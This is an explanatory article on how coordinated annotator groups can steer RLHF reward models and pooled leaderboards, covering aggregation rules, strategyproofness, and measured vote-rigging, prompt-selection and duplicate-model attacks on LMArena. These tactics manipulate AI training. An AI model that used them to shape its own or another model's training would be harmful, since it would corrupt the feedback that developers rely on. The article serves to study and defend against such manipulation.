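# How organized annotator groups can steer pluralistic reward models: averaging, mixture weights, distributional rules and max-min objectives

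## How preferences from many annotators are combined, and what a faction can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. A model that has only learned to predict text tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful ones. Developers therefore show annotators pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies that rely on the method.

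Annotators disagree, but the process usually has to end in one model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, as evidence that what people want from a language model is subjective and varies with context. Some rule merges their conflicting judgements, whether or not anyone chose it. That rule determines how far a large group can pull the model towards its own preferences, and whether anyone gains by answering falsely. Economists study such rules in social choice theory. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that standard RLHF largely sidesteps the choice of a rule.

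### From comparisons to a trained model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses, which gives them a reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They sample two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ and ask an annotator to pick the better one. From many such picks they fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, a second model that predicts how much people value a response. The link between values and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

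$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that the annotator prefers $y$, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal reward, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the annotator prefers it with probability 73%, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently minimizing $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))]$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response in each comparison and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

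The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response changes no predicted pick. Comparisons therefore measure how much more a person values one response than another, but not how satisfied that person is overall. Strength of preference appears only as consistency. Picks that go the same way nine times out of ten produce a wider gap in reward than picks that go that way six times out of ten. An annotator can therefore overstate a mild preference by always answering the same way, even without a rating scale.

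The last stage trains the policy $\pi$, which is the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a reward lead of only 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 7.4. A faction (a set of annotators who share an aim and can coordinate their reports or participation) may therefore need to shift the reward only slightly to change the model's output substantially.

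Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but it still has to combine the choices of annotators who disagree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this variant as increasingly popular.

### Four rules in notation

By default, developers pool everyone's comparisons, discard the annotators' identities, and fit one reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this model reproduces an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. That share is measured in labels, not people.

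The alternatives keep more of the disagreement among annotators. Below, $k = 1, \dots, K$ numbers the groups, $r_k$ is the reward model of group $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Each rule can include the same drift penalty, omitted here for brevity.

A **weighted average** maximizes the weighted sum of the groups' expected rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(x,y)]$$

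The classic defence of this form is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize it, a social preference that obeys the axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not fix the weights, so a faction has an incentive to seek weights that favour its members.

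A **mixture of reward models** applies when nobody knows the groups in advance:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')\big)$$

The expectation-maximization algorithm estimates the cluster weights from the data. It alternates between assigning annotators to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward model, until the assignments and models stop changing. In *MoPLEx*, Li and Wang (2026) extend the idea from pairs to longer rankings, and warn that the clusters can become impossible to identify once their number exceeds half the length of a ranking. The fitted mixture only describes the population, so developers still have to apply a rule to the clusters, such as the weighted sum above with the estimated weights.

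A **distributional reward model** predicts the whole spread of annotators' values for a response, and a lower-quantile rule scores the response by a point near the bottom of that spread:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[Q_\alpha(x,y)]$$

$Q_\alpha(x,y)$ is the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of annotators' scores fall. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) fits the spread of scores either as a bell curve with its own mean and variance or as probabilities over a fixed list of values, and needs no group labels. Its experiments use $\alpha = 0.01$, so a response that most people like and a few detest can score badly.

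The **max-min objective** maximizes the utility of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(x,y)]$$

Chakraborty and colleagues apply the max-min objective to the clusters of a fitted mixture. The objective does not depend on group size, so a group of 5% counts as much as one of 95% whenever it is the worse off. Size still affects estimation, because a minority that supplies few comparisons may end up with a very inaccurate reward model, as *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out.

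Max-min also requires a common scale for the groups' rewards, which comparisons cannot supply. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) observe in *MPO* that if one group's rewards are lower than every other group's for all responses, the optimal policy depends largely on that group. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, so a group can rank lowest merely because of how the rewards were normalized. Such a constant doesn't change which policy maximizes a weighted average, but doubling all of a group's rewards doubles its effective weight.

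### A running example

A small example with invented numbers helps compare the rules. Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Response A argues for the ban, B argues against it, and C lays out both sides. The population has two groups, which value the responses as follows.

| Response | Larger group (55%) | Smaller group (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
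| C (compromise) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, the larger group's utility is $p_A + 0.6\,p_C$ and the smaller group's is $p_B + 0.6\,p_C$. Each group prefers C, which gives it a utility of 0.6, to a coin flip between A and B, which would give it 0.5.

The example makes two simplifying assumptions throughout. First, it ignores the drift penalty, so the policy can take any probabilities. In real training, the penalty would keep the result closer to the reference model. Second, it assumes that utilities are comparable, so a 1 means as much satisfaction for the larger group as for the smaller. This is a strong assumption, because subtracting 1 from each of the smaller group's values would leave its comparisons unchanged but change the max-min objective. No response would then leave the smaller group better off than the larger,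 so the objective would depend on the smaller group alone.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferences are fairly weak. An honest member of the larger group would pick A over B in 73% of comparisons and A over C in only 60%. A member who always picked A over C would greatly overstate that preference.

### Numbers, participation and false reports

A group can get the outcome it wants in three ways. These look very similar in a table of results, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them.

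The simplest case is a group that dominates honestly because it is larger. In the example, the larger group has 55 of every 100 annotators, each annotator labels the same number of pairs, and each reports what they think. If A wins, nobody has cheated. People may still object to the rule or to how the developer recruited the pool, but fraud detection can't resolve those objections.

A group can look larger than it is, while labeling every pair sincerely, if its members label more pairs than others do or open more accounts. If the smaller group has 45 of 100 annotators, eleven duplicate accounts give it 56 of 111, enough to pass for the majority. Social choice theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from taking part under several names. Conitzer and colleagues note that this property matters for votes over the internet but not for a show of hands at a faculty meeting.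 Where organized groups take part as units, they can do the same thing by overstating their headcount. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models this by having each group report a reward model and a size, either of which may be false. Annotators who can choose their own prompts can use a subtler method, which is to select the comparisons they supply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both this selection and the labels themselves as ways to shape the outcome.

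Misreporting changes the preferences that annotators report without changing the number of annotators. Conitzer and colleagues give a simple case on a scale from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. If they do, an honest rating would produce an average of 5, while a rating of 0 would lower the average to 4, closer to the 3 that the evaluator believes correct. The evaluator therefore gains by exaggerating their dislike. Sun and colleagues describe the same pattern for groups, which gain by reporting a more polarized version of their own reward. In the running example, either group could claim to value the compromise, C, at 0 when it actually values it at 0.6. Whether this helps or hurts the group depends on the rule and on which group misreports.

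*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an annotator who lies in binary picks has a true reward function $r_i$ but answers every comparison as somebody with a different function $\tilde r_i$ would. For example, the larger group could pick A over C as if the gap were 4 instead of 0.4.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Identity checks and caps on labels per person work against duplicate accounts but not against an annotator who exaggerates from a single account. Reweighting groups counters dominance by numbers but increases the incentive to be counted as a member of a favoured group. Developers often cannot tell from the data alone which remedy they need. If A beats C in nearly every comparison, the annotators may really find C worthless, or they may find it quite acceptable and be exaggerating strategically.

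### Strategyproofness

A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the version of Kleine Buening and colleagues, let $D_i$ be the labels that annotator $i$ gives when honest, $\tilde D_i$ any set of labels produced by a false reward function, $D_{-i}$ everyone else's labels, and $J_i(\pi)$ the utility that annotator $i$ gets from policy $\pi$. The training procedure, which turns labels into a policy $\hat\pi$, is strategyproof if for every annotator, every lie and every $D_{-i}$

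$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

The inequality uses expectations because picks are noisy. A weaker condition, $\varepsilon$-strategyproofness, subtracts a small $\varepsilon$ from the right-hand side, so lying may raise expected utility, but never by more than $\varepsilon$. How reassuring this is depends on the scale of utilities. In the running example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 would be a twentieth of the utility gap between a group's best and worst responses, and few people would go to much trouble for that. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 would cover the whole gap between a group's favourite and the compromise.

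Under a strategyproof rule, an annotator does best by reporting honestly whatever the others report, and so has no use for information about them. This is an attractive property when thousands of strangers take part. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither an existing method that maximizes average welfare nor the MaxMin-RLHF method of Chakraborty and colleagues is strategyproof. They also prove that making a method fully strategyproof can greatly worsen the policy it produces.

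The definition does not fully fit a faction, because it lets only one annotator change their labels while everyone else's stay fixed. A faction changes many annotators' labels at once, and a rule that withstands each member separately can still be manipulated by all of them together. Sun and colleagues address this by treating the group as the participant. Their requirement covers a coordinated group's lies about its preferences and its size, and it counts any payment the group makes as part of the group's utility. The definition used by Kleine Buening and colleagues does not cover duplicate accounts, because in their model each annotator receives a fixed batch of comparisons and answers all of them. What it means for a method to be strategyproof therefore depends on who the participants are and what they can misreport.

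### When annotators would behave this way

The theory assumes that annotators care what the final model does and know roughly what others want, and that a faction can coordinate. Most results are theorems or experiments with simulated annotators that rely on these assumptions, which hold much better in some settings than in others.

The assumption that annotators care about the resulting model looks weakest for paid crowd work. Developers have recruited evaluators through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and someone paid to compare summaries may never use the model but does care about keeping the work. Coyne recounts that for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, the researchers chose annotators partly for agreement with their own judgements, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. They also wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.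 A faction could pass such screening only by agreeing with the researchers on most things and deviating on a narrow topic that the tests missed. Anthropic's researchers, in work from the same year, did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a few for very poor data.

Many crowd workers may not hold a preference that they could misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct an answer on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This weakens the case that most annotators answer strategically, but if the majority's verdict is that fragile, a modest number of people who answer consistently and with a purpose might well change it.

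The nearest evidence on open public feedback comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the responses of two unnamed models and the votes produce a ranking. Anyone with a stake in a model has a motive to manipulate the ranking, and one person can run many accounts, so coordination takes almost no effort. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no protection against bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) improved models' ranks by adding hundreds of new votes to a historical record of about 1.7 million. Both studies worked on offline copies, and a leaderboard is not a reward model, so the figures do not carry over directly. But a reward model trained on open public feedback would use the same input, pooled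 anonymous pairwise choices. The Arena's developers responded to the first study by adding more defences, including logins.

Stakeholder panels satisfy the assumptions best. Sun and colleagues consider departments of one company, or hospitals in one city, that share a single fine-tuned model. Such groups are affected by the result, know each other's priorities and can coordinate their answers before they report. Conitzer and colleagues accept that ignorance of other people's preferences, or of the rule itself, can reduce the incentive to manipulate, but they compare relying on it to computer security through obscurity. Panels mostly lack even this weak protection. They also give up the main defence used in crowd work, which is to validate annotators by their agreement with one another or with the developers' own labels. Coyne argues that developers should not do this when annotators have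 authority as representatives of a wider public, since disagreement is part of what the panel is there to express. A developer who accepts that argument can no longer remove someone for an unusual pattern of answers, and has to rely on the aggregation rule to limit what an organized bloc can do.

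## Averaged and pooled rewards: the pull of a large faction

Pooling, the default aggregation rule, offers little protection against an organized bloc. A pooled reward model reflects the preferences of whichever group supplies most of the labels, and training can turn a modest lead in labels into near-total control of the output.

### Why a single reward model averages its annotators

Take one prompt and one pair of responses, $y$ and $y'$. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a member of group $k$ picks $y$, and $\eta_k$ the group's share of the labels on that pair. A random label from the pool favours $y$ with probability

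$$\bar p = \sum_k \eta_k\, p_k$$

The reward model predicts some probability $q = \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, and its expected loss on the pair is

$$-\bar p \log q - (1-\bar p)\log(1-q)$$

This loss is smallest at $q = \bar p$, so the best prediction depends only on the average of the groups' probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues reach the same result by rewriting the loss as a KL divergence between the averaged choice probabilities and the model's predictions.

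In the running example, suppose that annotators always pick the response they value more. The larger group then always picks A and the smaller group always picks B, so $\bar p = 0.55$ and A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. A population of identical, nearly indifferent people who picked A 55% of the time would produce the same gap. Policy training then magnifies the gap. If A and B were the only possible responses, the reference model gave them equal probability, and $\beta$ were 0.05, the trained policy would produce A about 98% of the time.

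Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how badly the pooled model must fit a given group $u$. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features of the response. If $\phi^*$ holds the weights of the pooled model and $\phi_u^*$ the group's own weights, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

$D$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. $\epsilon$ measures how much further the group's choices are from some comparison group's choices than any other group's are. The bound grows slowly as the group's share of the labels, $\eta_u$, shrinks. The factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.5 when the group supplies half of the labels, 0.67 when it supplies a third and 0.91 when it supplies an eleventh.

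Their 2024 experiment shows a much steeper fall. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers trained single reward models on mixtures of the two groups' preferences. The base model was Tulu2-7B, which is small and old by present standards. The table gives the share of test comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. The last column, calculated from the published figures, averages the two accuracies weighted by group size.

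| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

Most of the damage happens by 2:1, where the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. The last column is more worrying for a developer, because testing the reward model on a random sample of the annotator pool would give about 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1. The developer would have no reason to suspect that the model had become worse for the minority.

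The policies trained on these reward models followed the same pattern. For three pairs of groups, GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the base model's, judging by each group's preferences. At 1:1, the minority's win rates were between 52% and 54%. At 10:1, they fell to between 45% and 46%, so by this measure RLHF left the minority worse off than no RLHF. The test used only 50 prompts, so a change of a few points in any one pair could be chance, but all three pairs moved in the same direction. In a smaller test with GPT-2, where 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones, the trained model wrote positive reviews without favouring short ones.

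Later work often starts from this effect. *PAFO* (2026), a method for personalized reward models, treats the model trained on mixed data as "majority-oriented" and fine-tunes it on the minority's comparisons. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) again uses simulation, with 60 programmed raters in three equal groups that want concise, detailed or technical answers. Each group is therefore a minority, and any two that agree on a pair of answers outvote the third by two to one.

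Evidence from human annotators is less direct. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, and suggests that majority labels make a classifier most overconfident on the posts that people disagree about. The paper presents the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. According to *Hidden Consensus*, a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues found that the annotators' demographic make-up can change how the trained model behaves.

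The clearest example from human data comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who used an Anthropic dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, and one trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%. A model trained on both halves did so for 25.1%, close to the midpoint. The two groups of annotators had different instructions, not necessarily different values, but a reward model trained without information about who gave each label, or why, cannot distinguish these cases.

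A larger or newer model would not escape the averaging, which follows from the loss function. It would only fit the average more closely.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With three or more responses, there may be no reward function that matches all the pairwise averages. In the running example, 55% of the pool prefers A to B, 55% prefers A to C, and 55% prefers C to B. Each share corresponds to a reward lead of 0.20. But if A leads C by 0.20 and C leads B by 0.20, then A must lead B by 0.40, while the 55% share for A over B implies a lead of only 0.20. The fitted rewards can therefore only approximate the three shares.

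Siththaranjan and colleagues prove which order of responses comes out of that compromise. It is the order of their Borda counts, which they define as

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of the pool that prefers $a$ to $b$. The name comes from an old voting rule in which every voter ranks the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. The reason for the match is fairly simple. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero makes each response's predicted win rate against the others equal its actual win rate, and a response's predicted win rate rises with its reward. The theorem assumes that annotators compare random pairs, that data are unlimited, and that the model can give any response any reward.

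The next table applies the rule to the running example. Each score is the sum of a response's pairwise shares, which ranks the responses in the same order as the average.

| Reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups honest | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | A |
| Smaller group ranks C above B | 1.10 | 0.45 | 1.45 | C |
| Smaller group ranks C above B, larger group ranks C last | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
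| Smaller group honest, larger group ranks C last | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | B |

When everyone reports honestly, A wins because more annotators favour it, although C has the higher average utility (0.60 against 0.55). The smaller group can raise its own utility from 0 to 0.6 by ranking C, the compromise, above its real favourite. Each member who switches adds 0.01 to C's score, so 11 of the 45 are enough. This misreport also raises average utility, so it is awkward to treat every misreport as an attack.

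The larger group can respond by ranking C last. If all 45 members of the smaller group have switched, at least 36 of the 55 have to do this before A wins again. The move also risks the larger group's worst outcome, because B wins if the smaller group has meanwhile gone back to honest answers. In every row of the table, one of the groups would gain by changing its report. A faction's best report under pooling therefore depends on its guess about what the other side will do, so leaks about the other side's plans would be useful.

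A Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it effectively replaces each annotator's value for a response with that response's percentile among all the responses. The honest scores would be the same whether C was worth 0.6 or 0.95 to both groups. They give the example of a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave the grants out, even though the information helps the students who need it far more than it inconveniences everyone else.

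Ignoring the strength of preferences has an advantage, since a small group cannot win by claiming to care enormously. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that pooling ranks responses by average utility whenever disagreement behaves like random noise with the same spread for every response. A faction with a single cause breaks that condition, because its members disagree with other people on one topic and agree on the rest. If annotators always pick what they prefer, no fitting method that uses only anonymous comparisons can recover the order of average utilities in every case.

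All of this assumes that annotators always pick the response they prefer. If they instead pick with the Bradley-Terry probabilities from the first section, the honest scores are 1.05 for C, 1.01 for A and 0.94 for B, so the compromise, C, wins. But A overtakes C in expectation if just five of the 55 people in the larger group start to pick their preferred response every time, without reversing any of their preferences.

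The outcome also depends on which responses annotators get to compare. Suppose the pool contains a fourth response, B′, a slightly worse copy of B that everybody ranks just below B. If everyone votes honestly, the scores become 1.90 for B, 1.65 for A, 1.55 for C and 0.90 for B′. B, the smaller group's favourite, now wins because even people who dislike it prefer it to its copy and so give it a point. A worse copy of A or C would help A or C in the same way. In ordinary RLHF the reference model generates the responses, so annotators cannot add copies, but a group that writes its own example responses could add them.

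### Averaging utilities and overstating them

A developer who knows which annotators belong to which group can fit a reward model to each group and average the rewards. In the running example, the compromise C wins with 0.60, against 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The larger group gets A only if it raises its weight above 0.6, either by recruiting more people or by inflating its share of the labels.

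The larger group can also get A by understating how much its members value C. If they value C at 0.6 but report less than about 0.51, A wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a report of 0.51 means picking A over C in 62% of comparisons, where an honest group would pick it in 60%. Ordinary sampling error could produce a difference that small, so no auditor could call it suspicious. If the larger group reports a value below about 0.18, the smaller group cannot save C, the compromise, even by claiming to value it at 1.

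The same tactic hurts the smaller group. If it reports a value below about 0.49 for C, A wins instead of the compromise, and A is worth nothing to the group's members. B cannot win because its score never exceeds 0.45. In this example, exaggerating dislike of the compromise helps only the larger group. That conclusion depends on keeping reports between 0 and 1. Without a cap, the smaller group could make B win by claiming it is worth 1.4, and the larger group could respond with a higher number.

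Kleine Buening and colleagues show how much harm a single annotator can do when a rule adds up rewards without equalizing how strongly annotators claim to care. They examine Pessimistic Social Welfare, a 2024 method by Zhong and colleagues that estimates each annotator's reward function and seeks the policy with the highest total reward, using deliberately cautious estimates. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so the caution has no effect on the result.

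Their simplest example works the same way as the larger group's lie about C. One response is worth 1/2 to each of two annotators, and a second is worth 3/4 to the first annotator and nothing to the other. If both report honestly, the first response wins with a total of 1 against 3/4. If the first annotator claims that the first response is worth nothing to them, its total falls to 1/2 and the second response wins.

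The more striking proof uses a feature of the responses that nobody cares about. There are $k$ annotators and two responses, $a$ and $b$. Each response has three features, and an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response $a$ | $\sqrt{L^2 - 2\varepsilon^2}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Response $b$ | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{L^2 - \varepsilon^2}$ |
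| True weights of annotator 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True weights of each other annotator | $B/(k-1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| False weights of annotator 1 | 0 | 0 | $B$ |

$L$ limits the size of the feature vectors and $B$ limits how strongly anyone may care. For example, let $k = 101$, $B = L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Response $a$ is worth about 0.01 to each of 100 people, or 1.00 in total, and nothing to annotator 1. Response $b$ is worth 0.01 to annotator 1 and nothing to anybody else. If annotator 1 claims to care intensely about feature 3, $b$ appears to be worth 0.99995, just above the 0.99990 that the other 100 people together report for $a$. The rule then picks $b$. Annotator 1 gains 0.01, but true total welfare falls from 1.00 to 0.01.

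Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, almost all of the welfare can be lost. These figures are sums over annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average, which would divide both totals by $k$ and leave their ratio unchanged.

The lie succeeds in this example because the honest annotators care so little: each has a weight of $B/(k-1)$, while the liar claims the full $B$, as much as all the others combined. If every annotator's weights had the same length, response $a$ would be worth about 100 in total and the lie would fail. Rescaling everyone to equal strength therefore blocks this attack, but it also ignores real differences in how much people care. Pooling also limits a lone liar, because an annotator who supplies one label in 101 can move the pooled share on any pair by at most about one percentage point.

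Those are worst cases, but Sun and colleagues find that under welfare-maximizing training a group can nearly always gain by lying. In their model, reported rewards are never negative, and each group's rewards are scaled so that either the largest is 1 or they sum to 1. Training weights groups by size and includes the drift penalty, and the trained model still gives every response some probability. If a group values at least two responses differently and places a positive value on every response, some false report leaves it strictly better off than honesty, whatever the other groups report.

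The group falsely reports liking its least favourite response even less than it does. Training then shifts probability from that response to others, all of which the group likes at least as much. A group needs no information about its rivals to do this.

In the running example each group already values its least favourite response at 0 and cannot go lower. A second theorem covers this case. If the drift penalty is smooth and strongly convex, honesty is suboptimal whenever a certain gradient differs from zero for some response, and Sun and colleagues argue that this is highly likely. For the KL penalty the gradient is easy to work out. Let $U_k$ be the expected utility that group $k$ currently gets from the policy, and $\tilde r_k(y)$ the value it reports for response $y$. Then

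$$\frac{\partial U_k}{\partial \tilde r_k(y)} = \frac{w_k}{\beta}\,\pi(y)\,\big(r_k(y) - U_k\big)$$

A group gains by overstating any response that is better than what it gets on average, and by understating any response that is worse.

Adding the penalty, which the running example has so far left out, changes the result. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability, honest reports produce C about 71% of the time and A about 26%. The larger group's utility is then 0.68 and the smaller group's 0.46. C, the compromise, is worth 0.6 to both, so the larger group gains by underrating it and the smaller group by overrating it. If the larger group reports C as worthless, its utility rises to 0.88. If the smaller group instead reports C as perfect, its utility rises to 0.59. Both groups can therefore gain by misreporting once the policy mixes responses.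 Sun and colleagues use results of this kind to argue for charging groups money for their influence.

### How few votes move a pooled ranking

Public model leaderboards provide the closest measurements, because they also fit a Bradley-Terry model to votes. The experiments below all use copies of past votes.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) start from the Borda result and find that the known weaknesses of that voting rule appear in about 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Strategic votes making up less than 2% of the total moved many models up two or three places. With up to 10%, the largest gain was 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Many of the useful votes did not involve the favoured model. Models still gained up to 15 places when voters followed a crude rule of choosing the favoured model if it appeared and otherwise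 the weaker of the two shown. Voters must recognize the anonymous models to follow this rule, and Fleisig and colleagues could identify open-weight ones with more than 80% precision.

Two of their other attacks need no false votes. In the first, the attacker picks prompts on which the favoured model is strong, and as few as 500 of these changed some ranks. One model climbed from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian. In the second, the attacker submits extra copies of another model that usually loses to the favoured one but often beats its rivals, much as B′ helped B above. Ten copies raised the favoured model by up to 15 places, although most gains were between one and seven. The two attacks together lifted one model by 45 places. For RLHF, the prompt attack is probably the bigger concern, because a check for dishonest answers would find nothing.

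The number of votes an attack needs depends heavily on how close the competitors' scores are. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of a gain from strategic voting was the number of rivals with slightly higher scores. The number of existing votes also matters. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that 381 votes would lift the lowest-ranked model in its test by four places, while the fifth-ranked model would need 3,127. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, the attacks that needed only a few hundred votes used every available pair, while attacks that used only the target model's contests were far less efficient.

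A larger dataset gives only proportional protection against manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed to sway the results grows roughly in line with the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% of them would be about 100,000.

The most extreme figure comes from *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, in which Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough. In both, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. This figure measures fragility rather than an attack a faction could carry out, because a faction can add votes but usually cannot delete other people's, and it would not know which two to delete. On MT-bench,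 where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the better questions and the expert judges explain the difference, which suggests that careful data collection helps even when the fitting method stays the same.

Rankings exaggerate the danger in one respect, since a tiny change can swap two models with nearly equal scores, whereas a reward model changes gradually. In the earlier choice between A and B, the 55% majority gave A odds of about 55 to 1 after training. If a faction adds 2% more labels, all for B, the odds fall to about 23 to 1 and the policy still answers A 96% of the time. The faction would have to add 10% to reach an even split. On a question that divides the honest annotators almost evenly, however, the same 2% could change which answer the policy gives more often.

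Fleisig and colleagues also tried a defence that keeps pooled votes but gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall. The largest gain from submitting copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Against the prompt attack, they suggest clustering prompts and weighting the clusters equally. A flood of Hungarian prompts would then have no more weight than any other cluster, but someone would have to decide how to define the clusters.

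## Mixtures of reward models: how group weights are set and inflated

A mixture of reward models preserves disagreement that a single pooled model would average out, but the developer must still decide how much weight to give each cluster when training a single policy. If those weights come from the annotators' data, a faction can change its weight by changing the data it supplies.

### Sorting annotators into clusters

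The expectation-maximization algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues needs to know which annotator made each comparison. It also needs the number of clusters and a starting reward model for each one. It then repeats two steps until the result settles:

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable each reward model makes that person's actual picks, and assign the person to the cluster whose model makes them most probable.
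2. Refit each cluster's reward model on the comparisons of the annotators now in it, using the same loss as ordinary RLHF.

In symbols, an annotator $h$ with comparisons $D_h$ joins the cluster

$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

The product runs over all of an annotator's comparisons, so the algorithm can easily sort even annotators with weak preferences once they have made enough comparisons. Suppose the algorithm already has a perfect reward model for each group in the running example. A member of the larger group picks A over B 73% of the time, so a single comparison of A with B would put that person in the wrong cluster 27% of the time. With eleven such comparisons, the error rate falls to about 5%.

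Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets. In each, GPT-4 simulated 60 users, split evenly between two groups with different preferences, and the algorithm sorted them into two clusters. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the correct cluster. But this is about the easiest case, because the groups were the same size, the number of clusters matched the number of groups, and none of the simulated users tried to mislead the algorithm.

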